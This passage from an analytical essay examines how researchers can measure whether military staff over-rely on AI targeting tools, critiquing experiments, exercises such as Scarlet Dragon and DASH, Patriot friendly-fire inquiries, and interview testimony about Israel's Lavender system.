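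In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested people closer to the real job. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, calls the project an experimental survey. Participants faced simulated decisions and assessed intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target.

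Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and the gap was widest when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Neither the article's abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap. In a study this large, "strong evidence" of aversion could refer to a modest difference. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants in two equal groups, each person made one decision, and about half the decisions were approvals, a gap of just over six percentage points would be statistically significant.

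The comparison with human analysts also answers a narrower question than the one critics and defenders of these tools disagree about. Suppose officers approve 85 per cent of nominations from human analysts and 70 per cent of an identical set from an AI, and half of the nominations in each set are wrong. The officers are more reluctant to approve the AI's nominations, yet they still approve at least 20 wrong ones in every 100. Dorsey and Bo's fear that human scrutiny has become too thin could be justified for both sources. An experiment can detect this only if it includes nominations that the researchers know to be wrong and that a careful officer could catch.

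The same is true of the result about detailed information. The researchers describe the extra details as "explainable AI" features, meaning that the system shows some of the grounds for its recommendation, and conclude that these reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. A smaller gap is an improvement if the recommendations are good, but if they are bad, the same change in behaviour means that more bad strikes go through. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

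A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, says that the second experiment supplied three pieces of source data with each scenario. If only the second experiment did this, the estimated effect of the data comes from comparing two experiments whose participants may have differed in other ways. Randomly choosing who saw the data within a single experiment would be safer. The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, some of the variation in approval comes from the operators' attitudes rather than the tool, and an army that measured reliance in one unit could get a different result in another.

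### Checking a replica against a secret original

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky call their replica "high-fidelity". The abstract does not name the original system, and outsiders cannot compare the two screens. People who have used the original could, but confirming that a detail is right may disclose classified information.

The replica's accuracy matters because participants judged the AI's recommendations differently once they saw more of the information behind them. If the real screen shows more than the replica did in the first experiment, or less than it did in the second, officers at work may behave differently from the participants. Even a replica that looks exactly like the real screen could still produce misleading results, because its fidelity also depends on things a screenshot doesn't show: how often the real tool is wrong, how many nominations arrive in an hour, and whether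 an officer can open the underlying phone record or photograph.

Researchers can make a replica of a targeting tool easier to check by publishing a working version, listing the evidence for each feature and marking the features they guessed. They can also ask several former users to rate independently how closely it resembles the original, and publish the disagreements.

A more convincing method, which needs no secret information, is to build several versions of the simulation and assign participants to them at random. The versions differ in the features the researchers are unsure about, such as whether a score appears as a number or a colour. If participants behave the same way in every version, an error in those features hardly matters. Otherwise, the researchers know which facts about the real system they need before they can apply the result to it. This method covers only the uncertainties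 the researchers thought of, and it does not reproduce the habits people form after months with the real system.

### Shoot or don't shoot

An experiment in Australia imitated a simpler tool that draws boxes around objects in a video and labels them. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. Some civilians in the area carried weapons, and the trainees' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

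In half the clips, a person in civilian or military clothing came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or woman holding a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The researchers gave the clips correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels, and showed them at higher or lower resolution. They counted it as correct to shoot if the person posed a real threat and to hold fire otherwise.

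Labels had no statistically significant effect at either resolution. Dobos and colleagues conclude that under some conditions such tools may do neither the good nor the harm that people expect, because users give them little weight. They add that the results do not show what would happen on a real battlefield.

The published estimates are too imprecise to show that the labels did nothing. Under the usual logit model for yes-or-no choices, they translate into the following predicted shares of correct decisions, averaged over every combination of object and clothing (or, for the passer-by, object and sex):

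| Clips | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin, higher resolution | 61% | 59% | 63% |
| Cabin, lower resolution | 50% | 54% | 41% |
| Passer-by, higher resolution | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| Passer-by, lower resolution | 89% | 91% | 93% |

The first row has the smallest standard errors, 0.21 for each label estimate. If the three label conditions were equally common, the standard error for the difference between correct and wrong labels is about 0.36, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.57 to 0.85 on the model's log-odds scale. If trainees with wrong labels made the correct decision 59 per cent of the time, those with correct labels could have done so between 52 and 71 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that a tool's accuracy moves decisions by 12 percentage points, an effect that would matter a great deal in a war.

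In the lower-resolution cabin clips, trainees did worst when they had no label. The estimate for "no label" is −0.55 with a standard error of 0.31, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Wrong labels apparently helped as much as correct ones, which is hard to explain just by people using labels more when they can't see well. Any box might have drawn attention to the object, but chance is at least as good an explanation. In the passer-by clips, trainees were right 89 to 96 per cent of the time whatever the label, so even perfect labels could not have improved their decisions much.

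The estimates also imply that in the higher-resolution cabin clips, trainees made the correct decision about 93 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle but only 30 per cent of the time when the person held a camera. They therefore shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. A correct label could have prevented many of these wrongful shootings if the trainees had believed it.

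Participants had good reason to ignore the labels. The researchers had told them that labels could be inaccurate, and across the full set of clips wrong labels were as common as correct ones, so the labels carried no information. Dobos and colleagues mention the warning as a possible cause of the result. A follow-up could vary what participants are told about the labels' accuracy and make the actual accuracy match.

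### Why the results disagree

Civilian participants in drone simulations run by Colin Holbrook and colleagues were much easier to sway. They judged from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. They then heard the opinion of a robot, which disagreed with them at random, and decided whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell well below its level before the advice.

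| Experiment | Participants | Evidence they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young civilians | Aircraft features, mostly visible | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice, civilians about twice as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Intelligence in the scenario | Fewer approvals for AI than for human sources |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Live view of the person | No clear effect of labels |
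| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | A brief image, already gone | Most participants' judgements changed when the robot disagreed |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The Australian trainees could keep looking at the person while they decided, and the cadets could compare an aircraft with three known features. Holbrook's participants had only a memory of an image, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the robot. Officers who review a program's claim that a man belongs to an armed group are more like Holbrook's participants, because they cannot see membership in a photograph. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was hidden, from their count of automation bias because participants could not have verified the advice. That is a sensible way to define an error, but it removes the rounds that most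 resemble judging a person from incomplete data.

How much people rely on a tool also depends on how often it is right and what they know about its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. After a long run of good advice, checking seems like a waste of time. The cadets' AI advice and the Australian labels were wrong about half the time. No armed force would keep a tool that inaccurate, and operators might check a better one less, so these experiments could understate the bias that develops around a good tool. But people also followed the robot's unreliable advice, which shows that they can rely too much on an inaccurate tool when they cannot tell that its advice is poor.

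Horowitz and Kahn begin from the finding that people grow more cautious about algorithms as a decision becomes more serious, and Shereshevsky argues that targeting is clearly that kind of decision. His experiment supports this, since the gap was wider when collateral damage was high. However, Holbrook's participants were also deciding whether to kill, and they changed their minds readily. None of the experiments had real stakes, so they compare how people respond to more and less serious fictional scenarios.

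Armies will most like the explanation that the results differ because of who took part, since the civilians deferred most and the military participants least. A controlled study by National Intelligence University (2023), a US government institution that educates intelligence officers, gives this some support. People who rated themselves as non-experts accepted an AI agent's suggestions significantly more often when the agent varied how it presented them. Self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. But the suggestions were about user interface settings, which is a very different task from choosing targets, and people who call themselves experts do not always perform best.

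The West Point comparison gave both populations the same task, and the civilians followed wrong advice more often. But none of these researchers gave military participants the drone task, in which people deferred most and could check least, so the results do not show whether officers would defer to the robot less than civilians do. Researchers could test this by recruiting civilians and officers who have worked in targeting, then giving half of each group the aircraft task and half the drone task in the same month. If the officers also deferred when the image was gone, military training would be a weak safeguard for tools that score people, but if only the civilians deferred, the case for training would be much stronger than it is now.

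Paul Lushenko's surveys of American cadets and officers measure attitudes toward military AI rather than targeting decisions. In one, a conjoint experiment, service members rated descriptions of military AI with randomly varied features, and they trusted the technology more when it was subject to international oversight. Kahn and colleagues summarise his work with cadets as showing trust in AI in theory, along with a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

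Such surveys are useful for learning which rules would make officers willing to adopt a tool, but they are a poor guide to whether an officer will catch its mistakes. The West Point data show how much stated attitudes and behaviour can differ. Kahn and colleagues found that civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. That fits the cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice. Yet the cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on the combined trust measure, and individual scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

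### What a short experiment leaves out

A cadet who identifies ten aircraft in 12 minutes does not have time to get tired of the software or used to it, so the experiment cannot show how prolonged use changes operators. An analyst who has confirmed thousands of the software's labels over six months may have stopped looking closely, or may have learned exactly where it fails. Which of these happens is one of the main questions in dispute.

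Lengthening the session helps only a little, because mistakes by a good tool are rare. If a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a participant who judges ten cases will usually see no mistakes, and researchers would need almost 13,000 advised decisions to observe as many cases of wrong advice as the cadets saw in the easy rounds. Researchers therefore insert wrong recommendations on purpose, known as seeded errors. Adding more of them makes it possible to measure people's responses more precisely, but it also makes the tool less like one that operators have learned to trust. One compromise is to give participants a long run of accurate advice and then a single serious error. This measures how people respond at the moment of greatest danger, but each person supplies only one useful observation, so the study needs many participants.

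Operators also act under orders, whereas a survey participant can reject a recommendation without having to explain the decision to a commander who wants 50 targets by evening. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified, the results could be harmful even if no individual showed automation bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. An experiment on individuals could also miss cases in which a careless analyst does little harm because a colleague checks the file.

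In the aircraft task, a participant who rejects a correct warning gets one answer wrong. In a war, an officer who rejects a correct warning about a missile launcher may lose the people it was aimed at, and one who accepts a false warning may kill a family. Researchers can describe those consequences or attach a small payment to them, but they cannot ethically make a participant believe that a missile is on its way. These experiments therefore cannot show whether fear of an attack would make an officer check the software's claim more carefully or stop checking it.

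## Exercises, operational tests and observation inside units

Exercises can include much of what a 12-minute experiment leaves out. Armed forces regularly rehearse targeting with full staffs, real equipment and commanders who expect results, sometimes for days. But they usually do so to train people or develop equipment, so they give everyone the tool and don't count mistakes. A few changes would turn an exercise into an experiment.

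### Turning an exercise into an experiment

Suppose ten targeting cells take part, each with analysts, targeting officers, a legal adviser and a commander. The organisers could draw lots and give the tool to five of them. It would be better for each cell to work with the tool on one day and without it on another, so that differences between cells, such as how careful they are, don't distort the comparison. The organisers would need two scenarios of similar difficulty, because staff who repeated the same one would remember where the missile launchers were. They would draw lots to decide which scenario each cell gets first and on which day it has the tool.

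Staff who have used the software for two years may have forgotten how to work by hand, in which case they will do worse on days without it than staff did under the old process. Comparing days with and without the software would then show what would happen if the network failed, which is useful to know, but not whether adopting the tool improved targeting. Some practice with the manual process first would reduce this problem.

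Because the organisers place the targets, they can also measure what the staff miss. If they park 40 mock launchers and 15 decoys in a training area, they can count the launchers that no cell nominated as well as the decoys that a cell approved.

They can also plant errors anywhere in the chain. For example, they might list a clinic in the database as a barracks, an error like the one at Minab, and record whether the analyst, the lawyer or the commander catches it. To separate deference to AI from careless checking in general, they could present the entry to half of the cells as the software's recommendation and to the other half as a colleague's. If the exercise uses live rounds, a controller must have the list of planted errors and stop any attack based on one.

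Seeded errors have to be rare, or the staff will hunt for them. Suppose a cell catches 16 of 20 errors hidden among 1,000 nominations. Its catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 per cent, even if each catch is independent. A force that wants to know whether its people miss one error in ten or one in three would have to pool results from many exercises.

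### Scarlet Dragon and the 2,000 people

The claim that 20 people with Maven did the work of 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used to develop its version of Maven. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, said in a speech reported by MeriTalk (2024) that the series began in 2020 as a fires exercise, which is practice in attacking targets with artillery, missiles and bombs. Participants find, identify and prioritise practice targets and then attack them, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds. Developers revise the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

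*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for CSET, reports that the corps has shown it can match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the comparison the same month on CSET's authority.

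Probasco gives no source for either headcount and does not say what "performance" means. It could mean the number of targets attacked in a day, the minutes from detection to attack, or the share of approved targets that were real. She also does not describe any test in which two teams worked on the same problem, one using the old process and the other the new one. Her subject is how the army and its contractors built the software, and she says that details of its use are not appropriate to publish. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise in June 2023, under an agreement with the corps, which also shared data from the system. Most outsiders get less access than this, but readers still cannot check the comparison.

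The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. Probasco's team saw software company engineers working alongside the soldiers, and at least 21 companies helped develop the system. If the 2,000 included people who ran networks and interpreted imagery, while the 20 are only those in the cell, then some of the work has moved outside it. The 2003 cell also faced a real enemy who hid among civilians, whereas the corps attacked practice targets.

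Even a fair count of staff would not measure accuracy. In reported tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while the corps's human analysts managed 84 per cent. Neither figure shows how well an analyst does with the software's help, which an exercise could have measured. That will matter more if the army reaches the pace it wants. According to Probasco, its leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 could spend no more than 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision, on average.

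Her study offers a little evidence on automation bias. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. People who deferred blindly would not have done this. But the study can include only the lapses that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many were missed. Seeding a known number of errors would let researchers measure the share that operators catch.

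### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force came closer to a controlled comparison in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At these two-week events in Las Vegas, companies and Air Force programmers write planning software and test it with military operators in simulated battles. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, held in April 2025. The Air Force held two more that year and planned another series for 2026.

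Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the second event the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and created 30 times more options than teams of people working without it. The U.S. Department of War described its accuracy as "on par with human performance" and said that two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which an officer would need 50 minutes to review at ten seconds each. In practice, the software would have to select the few that the officer sees, and a score for all 6,000 would not show how well it does that.

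Official accounts of the software's quality and output don't agree well. The department's release mentions one case in which only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. It says that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure is a prediction. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the "unbridled enthusiasm" of an official release with the more measured analysis an official gave at a conference days later. The Royal Australian Air Force, in a summary of a DASH experiment, reports 3 times as many solutions, rather than 30 times as many, with no loss of quality. It may be describing a different event or counting differently.

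At the third event, in September 2025, six industry teams and one from the Air Force supplied tools to American, Canadian and British operators. The task was to draw up courses of action, sequences of steps that carry out a commander's intent. A plan for a bomber attack might combine a route with refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software needed less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for people's plans.

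Henley, who works in the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved, does not say who judged the plans, how many they judged, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The human figure is surprisingly low for trained operators. The problems may have been very hard or unfamiliar, or the judges may have rejected plans for errors in fuel or timing that a computer seldom makes. In the second case, the software's advantage would be real but narrower than the percentages suggest. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not perfect.

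The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Suppose seven equally good tools each produced workable plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each. The top score would average about 95 per cent, by luck alone. A second round with new problems would show whether the winner was really better.

Although the work was described as teaming, the published percentages compare software with people. They do not show how often an operator using the software picks a workable plan, or notices when a proposed plan is among the 3 per cent that are unworkable. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that his team saw no hallucinations (confident but false output) in the third event, but this is reassuring only if the team had a reliable way of finding them.

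The Air Force could settle much of this with little extra work. It could put all the plans into the same format, hide their origin, have two experienced officers score each one separately, and publish how often the officers agreed. It could also add a third group of plans, made by operators using the software, and run a sample from each group against a live opponent in the simulator.

### Why 400 decisions can be a small sample

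Exercises produce many decisions but involve few teams, or cells. People in one cell share a commander, habits and sometimes the same misreading of the situation, so their decisions are more alike than decisions made in different cells. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between cells. It runs from 0, when cells don't differ, to 1, when everyone in a cell always decides alike.

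Take ten cells that make 40 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.2. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, is:

*design effect = 1 + (decisions per cell − 1) × correlation = 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8*

The 400 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 45 independent ones (400 ÷ 8.8). If the cells approve half of the nominations, a researcher who ignores the clustering will report a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, when the true margin is about 15.

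Keeping the same cells at work for longer adds little information. If each of the ten cells made 400 decisions instead of 40, the total would rise from 400 to 4,000, but the information would rise only from the equivalent of 45 independent decisions to about 50, and more work could never take it past 50. Twenty cells making 20 decisions each would also produce 400 decisions in total, but these would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones.

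This is the strongest reason to have every cell work both with and without the tool. If five of the ten cells use it and five don't, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates is about 29 points, and somewhat more after allowing for the small number of cells. If each cell makes 20 decisions with the tool and 20 without, differences in how strict the cells are cancel out, and the margin falls to about 9 points. That holds only if the tool affects every cell alike. If some cells rely on it and others ignore it, the margin will be wider, though the difference between them may be the most interesting result.

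Studying a single cell is worse than having a small sample, because researchers can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the people using it. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan led the work on Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps. Colleagues told Probasco that he was one of the country's best artillerymen, so his cell might have done well with any software.

### What a screen record misses

An exercise can show that a targeting cell let six of ten errors through without showing why. A system's record might show only that an officer approved a nomination at 14:02. An observer in the room might have heard a colonel ask a minute earlier why the list was so short, or seen the officer call a friend at another base because she distrusted the label. Workarounds, conversations and pressure from superiors leave little trace in the software, but they can determine whether an officer really checks a nomination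 before approving it.

Two detailed studies from inside American units show what researchers can learn from this kind of observation, though neither covers modern AI in live targeting. One follows targeting in a war before such tools existed, and the other concerns crews of an automated missile system.

Jon Lindsay, a mobilised naval reservist, spent six months of 2007 and 2008 at the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar, western Iraq. While he was there, the task force carried out more than 200 raids and captured more than 300 people. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) calls the result an autoethnography, a study of a group by one of its own members. He also used the case in his book *Information Technology and Military Power*.

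He found that the staff had no central screen for following the war. They copied and altered files on their own computers, lost track of where the data had come from, and usually did not or could not spell out all their assumptions. Even people in the same room worked from different pictures of the situation. The record of any single program would have captured only a fraction of this and made the process look tidier than it was.

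The task force drew its culture from the US Navy's commandos, the SEALs, who preferred raids to dealings with the local population. Lindsay argues that the staff's information work, including its constant patching of data, reinforced that preference at a time when contact with the tribes was arguably more useful. If such a headquarters adopted an AI tool, the unit might carry out more of the raids it already favoured. A researcher who compared the unit before and after could then blame the software for a bias its members already had.

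Lindsay had a stake in the conclusion. His job was to coordinate "tribal engagement" and other non-lethal work, and he often argued for it without success, so a finding that the unit raided too much supports his side of the dispute. He says so openly, so readers can allow for it. He also mentions a book about the same task force's earlier operations that he considers to have a heroic bias in the opposite direction. The reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XII-9* all praised his book, but their praise can't corroborate his account of what happened in one headquarters. A second observer from the raiding side could have corroborated it, or at least shown where the two accounts differ.

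He could not measure how the raids affected the province's politics, and he treats the organisation's inability or unwillingness to find out as a result in itself. His fieldwork is good evidence of how targets came to look like targets, but not of whether fewer raids would have made Anbar safer.

### Patriot crews after the shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot missile system detects and classifies objects in the sky and, in automatic mode, fires unless a person stops it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews fired on 11 objects. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. All three people aboard the two jets died. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory why the crews had trusted the automation so completely.

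*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how Hawley and his colleagues read the documents of the official inquiries, interviewed people around the air defence base at Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for matching equipment to the soldiers who use it.) They diagnosed automation bias, but traced it to decisions that others had made years before. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army drilled crews in routines, put inexperienced people in key posts and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question.

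A laboratory task could have shown that these operators followed wrong advice, but not that they were doing what the Army had taught them. The remedy depends on the cause, because warning people about automation bias does little if their commanders reward them for trusting the machine.

The second shootdown also shows how a bare record can mislead. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), units responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire before someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18. A record of just the order and the launch would suggest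 that someone had decided to shoot. A reader would have to know about the standby workaround and what the officer intended to see that nobody had.

*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that the Army later added a setting that requires the crew to consent to each engagement. The researchers advised on such changes for five years, which let them observe the units over time but also made them partly responsible for the reforms they were assessing.

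Hawley was hardly neutral in other ways. He worked for the Army, and in 1992 he had written an unpublished paper warning it about this kind of over-reliance. His account criticizes the Army severely, so loyalty does not seem to have softened it. A more likely bias is that he saw in the accidents what he had predicted. However, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, made similar recommendations a month after his team's briefing. Hawley could also observe what happened when the Army tried to fix the problem.

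That chance came in 2006 with an operational test, a trial in which soldiers use new equipment under conditions meant to resemble war before the Army fields it. The software under test was supposed to fix many of the faults exposed in 2003. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of the war were still "all-too-frequent". But the crews had been poorly trained before the test, so nobody could tell how much the software was to blame and how much the training was. The organisers rewrote events to remove tasks the crews could not manage, which produced what US auditors call a hollow test, one that teaches little about the system.

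The lesson of the 2006 test for exercises with AI tools is that the staff will look competent and the tool will look safe if the organisers make the scenario easier until the staff can cope. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Organisers should therefore seed some errors in situations that the crews have never practised, and should settle the scenario before they know how well the crews perform.

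Army testers relied heavily on questionnaires to judge how soldiers affected the system's performance. Questionnaires are a poor way to measure this because operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley put it. His team also felt enormous pressure to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes, which is a good reason to make test offices independent of the people pressing for release.

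### Being watched, and being one unit among many

Soldiers who know that a researcher is watching will probably check more carefully than usual, and so will staff who have heard that an exercise contains planted errors. Careless checking is therefore stronger evidence of normal practice than careful checking. If officers approve target nominations at a glance while a researcher takes notes, they very likely do so when unobserved. If they open every photograph and argue over every doubtful case, they have shown that they can check carefully, but they may not normally do so.

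People get used to an observer in time, so stays of months are better than visits of a day. A researcher can also compare the system's records from the weeks of the visit with those from the weeks before and after. If review times drop as soon as the observer leaves, the notes describe behaviour put on for the visit. Neither method helps if the commander chose which shift the researcher saw. Insiders like Lindsay largely avoid altering the behaviour they study, since colleagues stop noticing someone who works beside them, but those colleagues may not have agreed to be studied.

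Whether a finding applies to other systems depends on the kind of finding. Two of 11 Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 52 per cent, and the figure comes from one system in one short campaign. The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, whereas an analyst who prepares a target list with Maven may have minutes or days and can ask a colleague. There is therefore no good reason to expect the Patriot error rate to recur among analysts using Maven.

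The cause that Hawley identified, an organisation teaching its people to trust a system whose faults it already knows, could recur anywhere. A researcher can look for it in other units by asking what they teach about their software's errors. Finding out how common it is would require studying several units that differ in ways likely to matter. The 18th Airborne Corps is an unusual starting point because its soldiers helped to build their version of Maven and could consult the developers when it went wrong, so they had good reason to know where it fails. A headquarters that receives the finished product may be slower to switch it off.

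## Interviews and testimony from people who used the tools

Armed forces let very few outsiders watch a headquarters at work during a war, but journalists and researchers can interview the staff afterwards. These interviews cover real targets, real orders and months of use, which no simulation can reproduce. But somebody chooses who speaks, and readers often cannot check what the speakers say.

### Who chooses the speakers

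Journalists find sources through contacts, persuade them to talk, and usually promise them anonymity. For *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary about Israeli strikes in Gaza, the directors Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 soldiers and intelligence staff. Some took months to persuade, and other people refused because they feared reprisals, according to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026).

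Readers cannot look up an anonymous speaker's rank, job or dates of service, so they depend on the journalist's checks. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that the directors of the film *NAZA* say they compared the testimony with classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film shows no independent verification and that its makers did not ask the army to respond. It adds that the 24 interviewees discuss different subjects, from an AI system to the burning of homes, so they do not all support the same claim.

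Campaign groups collect testimony from veterans. The best known in Israel, Breaking the Silence, has gathered about 200 accounts since 7 October 2023, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The group knows its witnesses' names and can compare their stories. But soldiers know what it stands for before they contact it, so those troubled by the war are probably more likely to come forward. It also introduces soldiers to reporters, as it did for some of the ten Israelis in UA.News' *Der Spiegel publishes military accounts of the war in Gaza*. The same claim in a collection of testimonies and in a magazine may therefore come from the same person.

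Academic researchers normally choose interviewees who can help answer a set research question, and they explain how they found them. They usually promise anonymity, but readers can still use that explanation to judge whom the sample leaves out.

When a military arranges the interviews, it picks the speakers. The interviewer can be sure they hold the jobs they claim, and may also see the system, as Probasco's team did at the 18th Airborne Corps. But serving officers generally need permission to talk, and an officer who plans to criticise the software is unlikely to get it. The colonel who leads Matzpen, the Israeli army's AI and big-data unit, told the Jerusalem Post that the unit had played a key role in setting priorities for strikes on Iran. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reported on the interview and added that work that once took days now took hours or even minutes. Outsiders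 cannot confirm this, and it does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

### Six officers and Lavender

In January 2024, the legal scholars Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) that very little was publicly known about Israel's military AI. They had to rely on a few public relations pieces and some investigative reporting. That April, Abraham (2024) published *‘Lavender’* in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, reporting testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers that has become the main evidence that officers rubber-stamp AI recommendations.

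The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The most quoted passages come from one officer, "B.", whose words Common Dreams reprinted. According to B., staff at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but later confirmed only that the target was a man, from his voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens of them every day".

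According to sources cited by Ynetnews, the reported error rate of 10 per cent comes from a random sample of Lavender's predictions that the intelligence unit checked. The unit concluded that 90 per cent of them were accurate, and the army then approved Lavender for extensive use.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The Guardian's article on Lavender used the same six interviews, which Abraham had shared with the paper, so the article does not corroborate them.

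Fourteen months into the war, the Washington Post published a more independent investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. It drew on documents the Post had obtained and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The Post reported that checking a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours, which might seem to confirm Kahn and colleagues' doubts that checks lasted only seconds.

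But the range covers recommendations from both the Gospel and Lavender, so the longer checks may have been of buildings. In the same article, two people said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The Post's sources give longer times than B. but support B.'s description of what a check sometimes consisted of.

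| Claim | Evidence beyond the six officers | The army's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group | Three people told the Post about such a score | No system makes such predictions | Corroborated but denied |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Only reports based on the same interviews | Being in the database does not make someone a target | Number unverified, meaning disputed |
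| A check took about 20 seconds | The Post reports three minutes to five hours | Analysts must check independently | One officer's estimate, so no basis for an average |
| Staff sometimes checked only that the target was male | One person told the Post the same | Analysts must check independently | Corroborated, but how often is unknown |
| About 10 per cent of identifications were wrong | No audit by an outsider | No error rate in its reply | Unverifiable without the sample |
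| Officers could risk 15 to 20 civilians to kill a junior member | Military records and over 100 interviews | Thresholds decided who had to approve a strike | Thresholds agreed, their use disputed |

The last claim has the best support because investigators saw documents. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, they traced the change to an order issued at 1pm on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. But the order was about how many deaths commanders would accept, not how much officers relied on software.

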